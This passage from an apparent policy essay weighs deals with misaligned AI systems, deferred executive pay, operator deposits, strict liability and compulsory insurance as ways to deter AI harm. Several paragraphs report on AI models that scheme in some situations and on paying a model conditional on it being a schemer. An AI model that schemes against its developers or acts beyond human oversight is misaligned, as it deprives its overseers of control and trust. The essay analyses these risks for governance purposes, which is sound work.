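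Owning property would at least give an AI something a court could take away. Under present law, its owner can keep whatever the AI earns. Salib and Goldstein therefore see property rights as a precondition for imposing legal duties on AI systems.

The main objection to all such promises is that the AI may not believe them. People break promises, and competition between developers could tempt them to break these. Developers also train models on invented facts, so an AI may have trouble telling a real offer from a test. Negotiating is also risky for the AI, because the developer could learn its secrets and give nothing in return, and the AI by default forgets the conversation.

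*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a reply to the Redwood article, suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can complete soon and verify. That makes the promise of payment more believable, but it also removes the AI's long-term stake, because once the AI has been paid, it no longer loses anything if the future goes badly. A company that paid out an executive's pension early would have the same problem.

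Models may also lack preferences stable enough for a deal. Redwood Research mentions a model that schemes in some situations but only chases immediate reward in others. The version that accepts the payment might have little influence over the version that could later cause harm. The experiments by Dhoot and colleagues support this doubt, since the same model's caution changed greatly depending on whether its own resources or a user's money was at stake. Further training could also change what a model wants after it has agreed. A model might even agree for no particular reason, when it has no harmful behavior to stop. Redwood Research would make payment conditional on the AI being a schemer and able to help, which protects the developer's money but doesn't make the model's preferences more stable.

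### Letting people hold the claim

Many of these problems don't arise with the people who build and run AI systems, because they generally value money, expect to be around for years, and own things that a court can take. Courts could also enforce an executive's claim under existing contract law.

An ordinary executive pension would be a poor choice, however, because an AI company could seriously harm outsiders and yet pay all its debts. Deferred pay that shrinks after harmful incidents, like the performance bond William Dudley proposed for banks, would suit this risk better. Even with a one-year delay, a bonus would have been unpaid when OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach, though harms that emerge more slowly would require a longer delay.

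Such a bond could also encourage executives to hide incidents. Suppose an executive has $1 million of deferred pay and loses $200,000 if the company reports a breach, but all of it if outsiders discover a breach that the company concealed. Reporting costs the executive less only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. If that chance is 10%, concealment costs $100,000 on average, so to make reporting cost less, the deduction for a reported breach would have to be below $100,000 or the chance of discovery would have to rise. Outside inspections would raise that chance and would also stop executives from benefiting by not searching old records.

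Operators of AI agents could post a deposit, which they would forfeit if an agent caused harm. Suppose proper supervision costs an operator $1,000 a year and reduces the chance of serious harm from 3% to 1%. The deposit has to be at least $50,000 to make supervision worthwhile, because 2% of $50,000 is $1,000. If only half of harms are discovered before the operator gets the deposit back, the minimum doubles to $100,000. At an interest rate of 5%, tying up that sum costs $5,000 a year, five times as much as the supervision. Deposits may therefore be practical only for risky uses or wealthy operators.

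Liability doesn't require anyone to put money aside in advance. Gabriel Weil, whose work Salib and Goldstein cite, proposes strict liability and punitive damages for harm from advanced AI. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if nobody can prove it was careless. Punitive damages are paid on top of the victim's compensation.

The legal scholar Steven Shavell used the term "judgment-proof problem" for cases where a company can cause more harm than it can pay for. A company with assets of $100 million that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage creates an expected loss of $10 million. But it can never pay more than it owns, so its own expected cost is only $1 million. Limited liability leaves the accident victims with the rest of the loss, just as it does lenders when a company can't repay its debts.

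Compulsory insurance could close this gap. A fair premium for the full $1 billion would be $10 million a year, which the company would pay before any accident. If greater care reduced the risk to 0.5%, the premium would fall to $5 million, rewarding the company for being careful. But this works only if the insurer can tell careful companies from careless ones. If it charges both the same, insurance compensates victims without making anyone safer, and may weaken the incentive to take care. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of past cases, but they have no such record for disasters caused by advanced AI.

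Salib and Goldstein welcome rules that hold people responsible, but expect those rules to fail once AI systems can act without human oversight. This problem is serious for an operator who can neither predict nor stop what an agent does, since losing a deposit would be mostly bad luck. It is less serious for developers, who decide how to train a system and whether to release it. If they stood to lose enough, they would have a reason not to release systems that nobody could oversee.
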